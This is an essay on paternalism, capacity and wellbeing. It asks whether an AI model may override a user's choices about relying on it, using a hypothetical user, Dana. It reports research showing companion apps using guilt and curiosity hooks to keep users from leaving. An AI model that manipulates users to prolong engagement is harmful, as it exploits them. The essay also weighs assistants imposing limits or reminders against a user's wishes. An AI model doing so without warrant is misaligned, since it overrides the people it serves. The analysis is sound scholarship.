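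Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, doubts that voluntariness can matter as much as Feinberg thinks. Feinberg compares people's sovereignty to that of nations, and Arneson replies that a country keeps its sovereignty even if it bases its economic policy on "dreams and delusions". If people are sovereign in the same way, they should be free to make muddled choices too. And if we protect people from muddled choices because these can ruin their lives, the same reason applies to fully voluntary choices, which can also ruin lives.

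The comparison does fail here, but Feinberg's position doesn't depend on it. He wanted to protect people from harms they haven't chosen, and the man with the arsenic hasn't chosen to be harmed. Arneson's criticism is more damaging in the middle of the scale, which is probably where Dana is, since she is tired, partly informed and fairly sure of what she wants. The verdict in such cases depends almost entirely on where someone has put the threshold.

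### The Mental Capacity Act

The law of England and Wales has a more practical version of the condition. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people must assume that a person can make a decision unless someone establishes that she can't. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help her and failed. The Act's official notes give examples of such help, including finding somewhere she feels comfortable or asking an expert to help her express her views.

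Capacity is also specific to each decision. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide on a complex financial matter but can decide what to buy at the local shop.

These rules separate error from incapacity by focusing on how a person decides. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* draws the same distinction in Mill's work between a defect in a decision and the bad consequences of acting on it. Clinicians usually look for four abilities, which *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* lists as understanding, appreciating, reasoning and communicating. A bad decision may be a reason to check these abilities, but someone can have all four and still decide badly.

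Nothing in the notes suggests that Dana lacks any of them. She asks the assistant to choose between job offers, but that doesn't show she couldn't choose herself. People who ask an accountant to pick a pension fund may be able to pick one too. Even if she had become unable to choose between jobs, she might still be able to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

The verdict would change if, after a good night's sleep and a patient explanation, she still couldn't describe what she might lose by carrying on. It might also change if she had a fixed belief that the assistant would die if she stopped writing. Being drunk one night would merely be a reason to put off any important decision until morning.

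A finding of incapacity wouldn't put the assistant in charge. In medicine, the decision passes to a surrogate, as it did for Carl. According to Groll, the standard view is that the surrogate should follow any instructions the patient left while competent. If there are none, the surrogate should try to work out what she would have chosen, and ask what is best for her only if that fails. The Act requires anyone who decides for a person to act in her best interests and, as the Legal Action Group explains, to consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. If Dana lost capacity, the assistant might have good reason to encourage her to contact her sister, but it would have no special claim to manage her evenings.

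### Does a riskier choice need more capacity?

In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1986) influentially argued that the capacity a person needs to make a decision should rise with the decision's expected harm, because judging competence requires balancing her self-determination against her wellbeing. On this view, a slightly confused patient might have enough capacity to accept a life-saving transfusion but not enough to refuse it.

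If a patient can be competent to accept a transfusion but not to refuse it, she seems to be competent only as long as she agrees with her doctor, which is an uncomfortable result. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, tie competence to kinds of decision, and sort these by the information a person must understand and appreciate. Accepting and refusing a transfusion involve much the same information, so it is hard to see how she could be competent to do only one of them.

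Riskier decisions are sometimes harder to understand, but risk and difficulty often don't match. "This powder will kill you" is easy to grasp, while a competent adult may not understand the case for joining a trial of an experimental drug.

A better defence is that riskier choices call for more evidence of capacity, but not more capacity. If a doctor is 90% sure that a patient understands what she is refusing, that is enough to accept her refusal of a flu jab but not of a transfusion. This would also explain why the doctor questions a refusal of a transfusion more closely than consent to one, since wrongly honouring the refusal could kill the patient.

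Buchanan and Brock make a similar complaint about Feinberg, who put a person's right to decide ahead of her good but let her good determine how voluntary her choice had to be. Feinberg could use the same defence, and he did observe that people can never correct a mistake about whether an irreversible act was voluntary. But his rules require more voluntariness as well as better evidence of it, so he would have to revise them slightly.

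The dispute matters less for Dana than for someone refusing a transfusion, but an assistant could easily repeat the asymmetry by accepting "I'll cut down" at once and responding to "I'll carry on" with questions about whether she has thought it through. Her stakes are low, so one question is probably enough. If she were about to resign from her job on the assistant's advice, several questions would be reasonable, and the assistant should question her just as closely if she were about to turn down a promotion on its advice.

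### How a demanding idea of autonomy brings paternalism back

A stricter standard for what counts as an autonomous choice lets others override more choices while claiming to respect autonomy. *How Autonomy Can Legitimate Beneficial Coercion* (White, 2017) describes several ways this happens in medicine. If only choices that express a patient's deepest values count as autonomous, and respecting her means respecting only those choices, doctors may override most of what she wants without justifying it. A looser standard requires only that she understand her choice and be free of controlling influences, but someone still has to judge whether she meets it. That person's own values can affect the judgement, especially since people expect anyone thinking clearly to look after herself.

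White imagines a marathon runner with a damaged leg who wants experimental surgery. It has a 10% chance of repairing the leg and a 50% chance of leaving him in a wheelchair. Running may matter so much to him that the gamble makes sense. But an assessor who finds it crazy may conclude that he can't have understood the odds, and stop him in the name of his autonomy.

White recommends that doctors be open about wanting to protect their patients. She counts any interference in a person's own affairs for that person's good as paternalism, even when their choice isn't autonomous, so that whoever interferes has to justify it.

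The same thing could easily happen to Dana, since Nguyen and colleagues already include reduced autonomy in their definition of overreliance. A developer might say that it respects users' autonomy but that Dana's dependence has compromised hers. If "dependence" means only that she uses the assistant a lot and would be better off using it less, the developer is saying that she has chosen badly. The developer could test this reasoning on the case of a woman who talks over every decision with her husband each evening. If it wouldn't call her incapable of deciding to continue, it needs to identify something else that is wrong in Dana's case.

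### Weak self-control

Dana might agree that she should write less and still find herself typing at midnight. Feinberg discussed similar cases, such as the smoker who lights another cigarette while knowing it is unreasonable. Such behaviour puzzled him because it seemed fully voluntary. He thought that forcing these people to be sensible would infringe their autonomy, but that they could ask in advance to be forced, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

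Researchers can test whether people want this kind of restraint. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a random group of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached.

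Without being paid to set limits, 78% of participants set ones that restricted their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the study. Access to the limit-setting tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants valued having the tool for three weeks at an average of $4.20.

A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. When choosing between this scheme and a fixed payment, 24% of participants said they valued the scheme more because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

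Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants, who volunteered in 2020, weren't typical of American adults. The surveys also guided them through setting limits, so a setting buried in a menu would probably have had less effect.

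People also differed a great deal. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

Many people, then, do want limits on their future behavior, at least on social media. But the researchers let each person choose the limits, and a person who sets no limit hasn't asked to be restrained. The average of 48 minutes is a good reason for a developer to offer Dana a limit, but it doesn't give the developer the right to impose one.

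What Dana has said about her own plans matters much more. If she keeps planning a week off and coming back after two days, she has the kind of problem the tool was designed for. If she has also set an eleven o'clock limit and at 11:05 demands that the assistant remove it, her two instructions conflict, and there is a fair case for following the earlier one. If she has never wanted to write less, she has no failure of self-control to correct.

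A limit can be flexible. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short wait may help if temptation fades quickly. A short wait would also leave the decision with Dana, who might have a good reason to keep talking the night before an interview.

### Pressure at the goodbye

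Some products make it harder for users to stop using them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six companion apps. The simulated user ended each conversation with a goodbye, and the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, the wellbeing app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can operate without them.

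The team then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its answer. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt, neediness and mock restraint had smaller effects, but each kept people longer than the neutral farewell.

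The hint worked by making people curious, and all the tactics made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

In another of the experiments, people who read one of these exchanges rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app or complain about it. The most effective tactic was therefore also one of the least likely to provoke an objection. If Dana has never complained about how her assistant says goodbye, that is little evidence that it hasn't been pressuring her.

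These experiments measured a minute or two at the end of one paid session, and participants said goodbye because the instructions told them to. De Freitas and colleagues also chose to study companion apps instead of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. To apply their findings to Dana, someone would have to check what her assistant writes when she tries to leave.

### Who has to remove the pressure?

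Suppose the transcripts show that Dana's assistant often answers "good night" by hinting that it has just thought of something about her partner. Feinberg lists manipulation among the things that make a choice less voluntary, although his examples, such as subliminal and post-hypnotic suggestion, were more unusual. One could argue that her choice to stay is therefore void, and that the developer may end her evening conversations early without overriding anything she has decided.

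This argument applies to fewer choices than it seems to. Feinberg distinguished agreements that people make in unequal circumstances from agreements they make because of them, and the same distinction applies to pressure. The hints may explain why Dana stayed until half past twelve on Thursday, but they may have had nothing to do with why she opened the app at nine, or with her view, on a quiet Sunday afternoon, that the conversations do her good.

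The argument would also give a developer more authority over a user the more it manipulated her, because the developer could cite its own manipulation as grounds for taking over her decisions. A salesman who gets a customer drunk isn't entitled to enforce the contract she signs, but that doesn't make him her guardian. The developer's first duty is to stop the hints, tell Dana about them and let her decide again. The Mental Capacity Act likewise requires people to try to help someone decide before they conclude that she can't.

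Regulators and courts can similarly put the burden on companies. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms, and awarded $6 million in damages. Their brief also discusses laws that ban particular design features while leaving people free to use the product.

Pressure may continue to affect a user's choice for a while after it is removed. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, and those people were still using them less six weeks after the payments ended. A habit formed under pressure might last as long. If so, Dana's answer two months after the hints stop would be better evidence of what she wants than her answer the next morning. If she were in immediate danger, the developer could step in briefly to check on her, as Feinberg's policeman does, even though it had caused part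 of the problem.

The hardest part is telling pressure from appeal, since an interesting conversation also keeps people up. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose a feature if they decided in advance. The developer could show Dana the goodbye messages one afternoon and offer her a switch to turn them off. If she turned them off and began going to bed at half past ten, her late nights would look like the result of pressure from the product. If she turned them off but still talked to the assistant most evenings, manipulation would no longer be a reason to set her choice aside, though she might still have grown used to having little besides the assistant.

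## When could a user's wellbeing justify overriding their choice?

Suppose Dana is competent, has heard what the assistant noticed, and has switched off its goodbye messages. She still talks to it most evenings, and she now sees her friends once a month instead of every week. The choice is her own, so anyone who wants to override it has to argue that it is bad enough for her to justify stepping in. Overriding a choice on that ground is hard paternalism. Its main defence is the welfare view, which holds that whether to defer to someone's choice ultimately depends on what makes people's lives go better.

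### The welfare argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether others should defer to a person's choice about her own life depends finally on how well people's lives go as a result.
2. Deference usually makes people's lives go better, both because they tend to know what is good for them and because interference has costs of its own, such as anger and lost freedom.
3. Sometimes, however, another party has good evidence that a person's choice is bad for her, and that overriding it would do more good than harm even with those costs included.
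4. So, in such cases, that party may override her choice.

A defender of sovereignty can accept premises 2 and 3, and would reject premise 1.

If the argument works, Dana's right to decide depends partly on who knows best. One reason to defer to her is that she probably knows her own good, and this reason weakens as the assistant's evidence improves. But overriding her would take away some of her freedom, and probably anger her, even if she were wrong about her evenings, so better evidence doesn't remove every reason to defer.

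Estlund found that the inference from expertise to authority lacks a premise. The welfare view supplies it by holding that whoever can make a person's life go better by overriding her may do so. This is a narrower claim than that whoever knows best may rule. A neighbour might see Dana's mistake clearly and still make her life worse by interfering, because she would never forgive him.

### What would count as worse off?

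Premise 3 depends on what is good for Dana, and philosophers disagree about that. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sorts theories of wellbeing into four families. Each gives a different weight to Dana's statement that seeing her friends once a month suits her.

Hedonic theories identify wellbeing with happiness, so what Dana says about her evenings is nearly conclusive evidence of how good they are while they last. It is much weaker evidence of how happy she will be in five years, or would have been if she had gone out on Fridays.

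Another family of theories holds that a life goes well when people get what they want. Dana seems to have the most authority here because she knows what she wants, though whether she has got it can depend on facts outside her mind. If she wants to be someone her sister can count on, her sister can better judge whether she is. Some versions also count only the desires Dana would have if she were well informed, which nobody, including Dana, can directly observe.

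On a closely related view, a person's wellbeing depends on whether she is succeeding at what she values most. Dana may want to stay in tonight and also value being a loyal friend. Her word is strong evidence of whether she values loyalty, but weaker evidence of whether she has been loyal.

According to objective list theories, some things, such as close relationships and accomplishments, are good for people whether or not they want them. According to perfectionist theories, the last of the four families, wellbeing depends on how well someone exercises human capacities such as practical wisdom. For a perfectionist, Dana may lose something by handing her decisions to the assistant even if it decides better than she would. Her testimony is still evidence of facts such as how many friends she has, but whether she is content with those friendships matters little. The philosopher Sarah Conly quotes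 Gerald Dworkin's view that someone who lives a dull life without close friendships "has not had a good life, even if he thinks he has".

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) doubts that such lists can be right, because for any item on them, some people seem to do well without it. St Jerome, for example, lived alone and studied. Unlike a lonely man frantically trying every dating site, he chose solitude. By this standard, it matters a great deal whether Dana wanted a quieter life or her friends gradually stopped ringing.

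Laukkonen and colleagues would rather combine the theories than choose between them. That works when the theories agree. If Dana were sleeping three hours a night, she would be worse off on nearly any of them. But they disagree about the monthly dinners, so an assistant that restricted her evenings for her own good would have to side with some theories against others.

### Conly's case for coercion

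Conly defends laws that force people to do what is good for them, though she lets their own goals determine what that is. She starts with a man about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. If he won't believe a warning, she would pull his arm away from his mouth. Feinberg would probably agree, since the man hasn't chosen to poison himself.

Conly then argues that smoking is much the same. Smokers have heard the warnings, but they only "sort of know" the dangers, and most wish they had never started. She finds no clear line between informed and uninformed choices, or between a ban and a tax so high that people can't afford cigarettes. She concludes that the only useful test of a paternalistic measure is whether it does more good than harm.

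A difference of degree can still be a real difference, though. It may be unclear whether a woman of 5 feet 9 is tall, but a woman of 6 feet 2 certainly is. The man with the antifreeze doesn't know what is in the bottle, whereas Dana has heard everything the assistant has to say and disagrees. Conly's better argument is that if we would save a man from a fatal mistake about a drink, it is inhumane to leave others to ruin their lives just because they knew the facts when they made their mistakes.

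She sets four criteria for a coercive measure:

- The activity really does conflict with people's own long-term goals.
- The measure works, both in reducing the activity and in producing the benefit that was the point of reducing it.
- Its benefits exceed its costs, including how people feel about the restriction.
- It is the most efficient way to get the result.

Conly thinks New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants was clearly justified. Trans fats contribute to heart disease, restaurants complied with the ban, and an earlier campaign for voluntary change had failed. Diners also lost almost nothing, because hardly anyone has a particular taste for trans fats. Conly is much less sure about the city's proposal to stop people buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Food stamp users could pay in cash instead, or switch to juice with just as many calories. She also counts giving up drinks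 they enjoy as a real loss, and the rule might stigmatise them.

If a developer ended Dana's conversations after an hour, the limit would have the same problems. She could switch to another assistant, much as someone could pay for the drink in cash. Or she could watch television until midnight, and then she would use the assistant less but still not have her friends back. She also likes the conversations, as people like soft drinks but not trans fats.

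Conly also gives this power to elected governments, not private parties. She argues that everyone is prone to errors of reasoning, so these errors can't justify one group ruling another. Elsewhere in the book, she worries about companies that hold personal information without being accountable to the people it concerns. An AI developer that restricted Dana on the basis of its notes would be such a company. Her argument therefore supports regulating assistants much more than letting them regulate their users.

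### Pope's seven conditions

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope meant his defence of hard paternalism to cover any relationship, including those between doctors and patients and between spouses. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, argues that restricting someone for her own good is justified only if it meets all seven of these conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that the other six hold.
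2. The aim is to protect her from significant harm.
3. The restricted conduct matters little to the life she wants to lead, or matters a lot to her but irrationally.
4. No morally preferable alternative would restrict her less.
5. The restriction will probably work.
6. It prevents more harm than it causes.
7. It restricts her no more than necessary.

Pope requires that the aim be to prevent harm, not to provide a benefit. He compares this to stopping a plane from crashing rather than diverting it to a nicer destination. By this standard, an assistant couldn't restrict Dana's use to give her a richer social life than she had before she started using it.

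Losing friends can be a significant harm. Pope borrows a list of basic interests from Feinberg that includes being able to "enjoy and maintain friendships", and he counts a setback as significant when it pushes such an interest below a tolerable minimum. Seeing friends once a month is probably above the minimum, but having nobody to call in an emergency would be below it. Even then, a person's central projects take priority. If Dana had given up her social life to write a novel that meant everything to her, Pope would not count the loss as significant harm.

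Seat belt laws are his standard example of a restriction that takes little from people, because going without a seat belt is important to hardly anyone. A ban on mountain climbing would take much more from people who have built their lives around it. Limiting Dana's evenings with the assistant would fall somewhere in between. Confiding in it about her partner may matter to her a good deal, while the last forty minutes before one in the morning may be only habit.

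The demand for strong evidence is probably the hardest for an assistant to meet. Pope includes it partly because people have so often used protection as a pretext. American courts once barred women from the legal profession as too timid and delicate. By contrast, in 2002 the US Supreme Court allowed the oil company Chevron to refuse a refinery job to a man with a liver condition, because it had relied on objective evidence of a specific risk to him. When the evidence is inconclusive, Pope would leave the person alone. An assistant that has noticed a pattern in Dana's messages, and has to guess how common unhealthy reliance is, doesn't yet have the kind of evidence Chevron had.

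### What Dana would lose

People who care only about wellbeing can still have strong reasons to leave others alone. Rosa Terlazzo, in *Autonomy and Settling*, uses such reasons to explain why adults, but not children, should be exempt from paternalism. She draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea of settling, which means treating some question about how to live as closed and building on the answer. Someone who has settled on a religion or a career has plans, relationships and a sense of herself that depend on it. Forcing her away from it damages all of these, even if the alternative would have been better at the start. Children have settled much less, so interference does less damage of this kind.

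Terlazzo's argument is a good reply to Conly, who attacks the value of autonomy by citing evidence that people reason badly. The argument doesn't depend on people being especially autonomous, because people who chose something for poor reasons can still have a great deal invested in it.

Terlazzo's argument protects some choices much better than others. She remarks that we learn more about who someone is from their having been a Catholic than from their having occasionally eaten kale. She thinks her argument may count even against trivial paternalism, but she doesn't claim that paternalism is always wrong.

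Dana may have decided, after a bad year of parties, that she wanted fewer people in her life. If so, an assistant that raised the subject every evening would harm her even without restricting her, because she could never treat the question as settled. If she instead drifted into spending her evenings this way without deciding to, she has less invested in them, and restricting them would do less of the damage Terlazzo describes.

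Intervening can also make the user resentful, which can defeat the purpose. In *Position*, which calls for language models designed to promote users' wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom. If the assistant told Dana to see her friends, she might stay in partly to show that the choice was hers.

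She might also become more guarded with the assistant, and could make up lunches or stop mentioning her partner. The assistant would have less accurate information about her, and would be less able to help if something much worse went wrong. Persuasion has drawbacks too. Conly observes that people may sometimes prefer a restriction to constant hectoring.

### How sure would the assistant have to be?

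A simple formula shows how the chance of being wrong affects the decision. Let p be the probability that Dana's reliance is unhealthy. Let B be the benefit to her of intervening if it is unhealthy, and C the cost to her if it is not. Intervening makes her better off on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Dividing both sides by p × C shows that the benefit must be more than (1 − p)/p times the cost. In the earlier invented example, a user with Dana's pattern and denial had a 21% chance of having a problem if unhealthy reliance was rare, and a 68% chance if it was common. The benefit must be more than about 3.8 times the cost at 21%, but only about half the cost at 68%. Uncertainty about the base rate alone changes the requirement eightfold.

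B is less than the full harm of unhealthy reliance because the intervention may fail, and it annoys the user even if she needs it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unhealthy reliance would lower Dana's wellbeing by 40 points over a year. She has asked not to be reminded about her friends, and the developer of her assistant is considering whether to remind her once anyway, remind her ten times, or end every conversation after an hour. Suppose also that ten reminders are no more likely to work than one.

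| | One reminder | Ten reminders | Hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Harm prevented on average, if her reliance is unhealthy | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Cost to her, if her reliance is unhealthy | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Net benefit if unhealthy (B) | 3.8 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost if healthy (C) | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Average gain when p = 21% | +0.6 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| Average gain when p = 68% | +2.5 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

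The hour limit costs more if her reliance is healthy, because she then also loses conversations that were doing her good.

At 21%, only the single reminder is better than doing nothing. At 68%, all three measures are, but the single reminder still does the most good. The hour limit would then satisfy the formula but not Conly's requirement that a measure be the most efficient one. It would also fail Pope's demand for strong evidence, since the developer would have about a one in three chance of restricting someone who was fine.

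### A rule or a fresh decision each time?

Someone who cares only about wellbeing might do better to adopt a general rule of deference than to calculate p, B and C for each user, even though the formula seems to imply that an assistant should make that calculation and act on the answer.

The assistant will often get p wrong. Suppose it imposes the hour limit whenever its estimate is 68%, but for some of these users the correct figure is 21%. The limit loses 5.1 points on average for each of those users and gains 1.5 for each of the others. To do better than a rule against hour limits, the assistant's estimate would have to be correct for more than three quarters of the users it limits. Nobody has shown that an assistant can be this accurate, and its developer has financial and legal reasons to prefer some errors to others.

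A rule can also help users whom the assistant would never have restricted. If they know the assistant won't act against their instructions because of something they tell it, they can talk about a bad week without worrying about the consequences.

One objection is that a rule will sometimes forbid an intervention that would help. If the assistant were certain that a limit would save Dana years of misery, and the rule's only purpose was wellbeing, following it would seem perverse. One answer is to write exceptions into the rule for serious, well-evidenced harms. Mill held roughly this position on government interference in the economy. In a passage that Pope quotes, he wrote that every departure from laissez-faire is an evil "unless required by some great good". But the exceptions have to be few and clear, because an assistant that looked for one every time Dana disagreed with it would be deciding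 case by case again.

Pope reports a middle position from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who defend particular acts of hard paternalism by doctors but warn that a policy of permitting such acts often isn't worth the risk of abuse. A doctor can make an exception for one patient, but a developer can hardly make one for Dana alone, because an assistant that treats her differently will also treat everyone with similar notes differently.

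This partly answers the earlier question of whether a practice justified by welfare can forbid people to consider welfare in a particular case. It can, if considering it would do more harm. But this argument depends on the assistant being a poor judge of unhealthy reliance. If the assistant became very good at spotting it, the case for the rule would weaken, and so would Dana's right to decide.

### Autonomy as part of a good life

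So far, the formula has counted Dana's anger and her lost evenings. If running her own life is itself part of what makes it go well, overriding her costs something more, even if she never notices. Call this extra cost a. She pays it whether or not her reliance is healthy, so it lowers B and raises C by the same amount:

p × (B − a) > (1 − p) × (C + a).

This simplifies to

p × B − (1 − p) × C > a.

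The average gain from intervening now has to exceed a instead of zero. Unlike the other terms, a doesn't depend on p, so the assistant can't reduce it by becoming more certain. If a is 2 points for the hour limit, the average gain of 1.5 at 68% is no longer enough.

But autonomy can also count in favour of intervening, as Mill's argument about exercising one's judgement can. Suppose that, if Dana's reliance is unhealthy, the hour limit would give her back 3 points' worth of control over her life on average. With a 68% chance that it is unhealthy, this adds about 2 points to the expected gain, which cancels out a. So people who agree that autonomy is part of wellbeing can still disagree about Dana, because they may disagree about whether the limit or the reliance takes more control away from her.

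A larger value for a wouldn't satisfy a sovereignty theorist, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh any finite value. More fundamentally, she objects to someone else doing the sum, as Bob objected when his doctor weighed his refusal and then let him have his way. Under the formula, a figure of 21% means the developer shouldn't impose the hour limit, as the sovereignty theorist wants. But if a new survey showed that unhealthy reliance is more common than anyone thought, the figure could rise to 68%, and Dana would lose the decision without having done anything differently.

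Some philosophers defend this by giving a person's own good no weight at all, an approach that Grill criticised and that van Oosterum (2024) also rejects in *Paternalism and Exclusion*. According to Pope, even Feinberg eventually retreated from it, conceding in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, published two years after *Harm to Self*, that a person's own good always counts for something, though rarely if ever for enough to justify overriding her. Pope treats this as a major change, while Feinberg called it trivial. The concession probably changes little about Dana's evenings in practice, but it matters a great deal in principle because it lets her critics argue that her own good counts for enough to justify overriding her choice.

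### Designing assistants for flourishing

AI researchers have begun to face the same conflict, since training assistants on people's preferences can reward answers that aren't good for those people. Laukkonen and colleagues give the examples of preferring flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. They want developers to train assistants to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm.

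They try to keep this from becoming paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. They compare the assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose patients or clients benefit from expert judgement but keep the final choice. A user who just wants her instructions followed could choose a system that follows them.

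Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. A user could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. In the wellbeing mode, the assistant would look for patterns over time. One of their examples, dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions, describes Dana well. If the assistant saw such a pattern, it might slow the conversation down, say what it had noticed and ask whether the user wanted a different mode, before moving on to stronger suggestions or outside support. The user could always overrule it.

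Their comparisons are less careful than their proposal. They say that the people we trust don't simply please us, and mention a parent who refuses a child's demand for sweets alongside a therapist and a mentor who are willing to disagree. But the mode they describe is like the mentor, who can only say that an idea is bad, whereas a parent may withhold the sweets.

The proposal avoids most of the conflict between wellbeing and the right to decide because users choose the mode. But Dana has never opted in to anything, so her assistant needs a default. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people, and ask for audits of both. They don't say how much weight the default should give to Dana's wellbeing when she disagrees about what is good for her.

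They also leave open what the assistant should do when measures of wellbeing conflict. They suggest using established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler, which asks about several parts of life, including relationships. Dana might score higher than last year on the first but lower on the relationship questions of the second. Somebody would then have to decide which result to train the assistant on, which raises the old dispute between theories of wellbeing. Both questionnaires also rely on people's own reports, so an assistant trained on them would learn what is good for users largely from users themselves.

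Opting in can create a conflict between a user's earlier and later choices. Suppose Dana chooses the coach in January, after a week's thought, and asks it to challenge her if she stops seeing people. In April it challenges her, and at one in the morning she irritably switches it back to concierge. Under the proposal, the assistant follows her later instruction.

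## Can the user's own reflective judgement settle the disagreement?

Dana's considered choice of the coach in January can seem more truly hers than her irritable dismissal of it in April. This suggests a compromise between the sovereignty view and the welfare view, in which an assistant judges Dana's reliance by her own standard. That standard could be her reflective endorsement, which is the approval she would give after informed and careful thought, whether or not she gives it now.

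Anthropic has adopted a version of this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. *Claude's Constitution* says the case is different if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest.

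The mention of her interest brings back the dispute that the compromise was supposed to avoid. Suppose Dana would endorse her evenings after a month's thought, but they are still bad for her. Her reliance is then acceptable if the test is what she would endorse on reflection, but perhaps not if the test is her interest. If "interest" means whatever she would endorse, the passage is consistent, but it leaves open how anyone could find out what she would endorse.

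### Mr. R.

A standard can also be someone's own in more than one sense. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Ben-Moshe compares two patients whose carers think the patients are mistaken about what matters.

A Jehovah's Witness has refused blood on religious grounds, but a physician gives it to him during an operation. The physician thinks the refusal is mistaken because their society regards religious beliefs as mistaken.

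Mr. R. is 42, married, and has three children. A fall from a horse has paralysed him from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity and a clear explanation from his doctors, he asks them to disconnect it. But two years earlier, imagining an accident like this one, he told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern concludes that Mr. R. is not himself because of the trauma, and that the doctors shouldn't disconnect the ventilator.

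The physician and the intern both act paternalistically, but the physician applies an external standard, one that doesn't come from the patient's values. The intern's standard is internal, because it consists of judgements that Mr. R. would make under suitable conditions. Under Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, the physician substitutes society's judgement for the patient's, while the intern substitutes Mr. R.'s better judgement for his present one. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, though he allows that in practice its risks may outweigh its benefits.

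An assistant that told Dana "people need friends" would be applying an external standard. It would be applying an internal standard if it reminded her that she wrote in her first week that she would be lost without her friends.

### The true self and the ideal self

Mr. R.'s better judgement could be that of his true self, meaning the stable and fairly coherent values that he holds most strongly and that are most central to his outlook. Or it could be that of his ideal self, meaning Mr. R. as he is now, except that he imagines his options more fully or has fewer contradictions among his values. Ben-Moshe points out that the two can differ, since a person's deepest values needn't be the ones he would hold after imagining his options fully.

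Evidence about the true self mostly comes from the past, like Mr. R.'s conversation with his wife, while evidence about the ideal self mostly comes later, once he has properly imagined his new life and can tell others what he thinks. Until then, they can look for signs that he hasn't properly imagined it, such as wanting the ventilator off as soon as possible while saying that he most values seeing his son get married next year.

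Dana's assistant has more evidence about her past than about her future. Her remark about being lost without her friends is some evidence of her true self. But the assistant has known Dana for three months, mostly in the evenings, whereas Mr. R.'s wife had known him for years. The phrase "on reflection" also suggests the ideal self, and an old remark is weak evidence of that. Dana may have been sociable all her life and still choose the quiet evenings if she vividly imagined a year of them and a year of parties.

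The assistant can't tell from a contradiction which value Dana would keep, either. Suppose she says that seeing people once a month suits her, and also that few things matter more to her than being a loyal friend. She could resolve this by ringing her friends more often, or by admitting that loyalty matters less to her than she thought. Mr. R. could likewise decide to wait for the wedding or to miss it. A contradiction does give the assistant a reason to ask Dana about it.

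### Could she come to accept the standard?

Ben-Moshe raises the objection that a patient who resents doctors for forcing their values on him may resent them just as much for forcing on him the values of an improved version of himself. Ben-Moshe replies that it matters whether the patient could come to accept those values by deliberating. If Mr. R. could reach them by reasoning from his current beliefs, the intern is holding him to something he could recognise as his own. The intern's position is much weaker if Mr. R. could accept them only after a nonrational conversion or a blow to the head.

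Ben-Moshe calls paternalism constitutively internal if the standard it applies consists of the person's own judgements, and epistemically internal if she could come to accept that standard by deliberating. He finds paternalism easiest to justify when it is internal in both ways.

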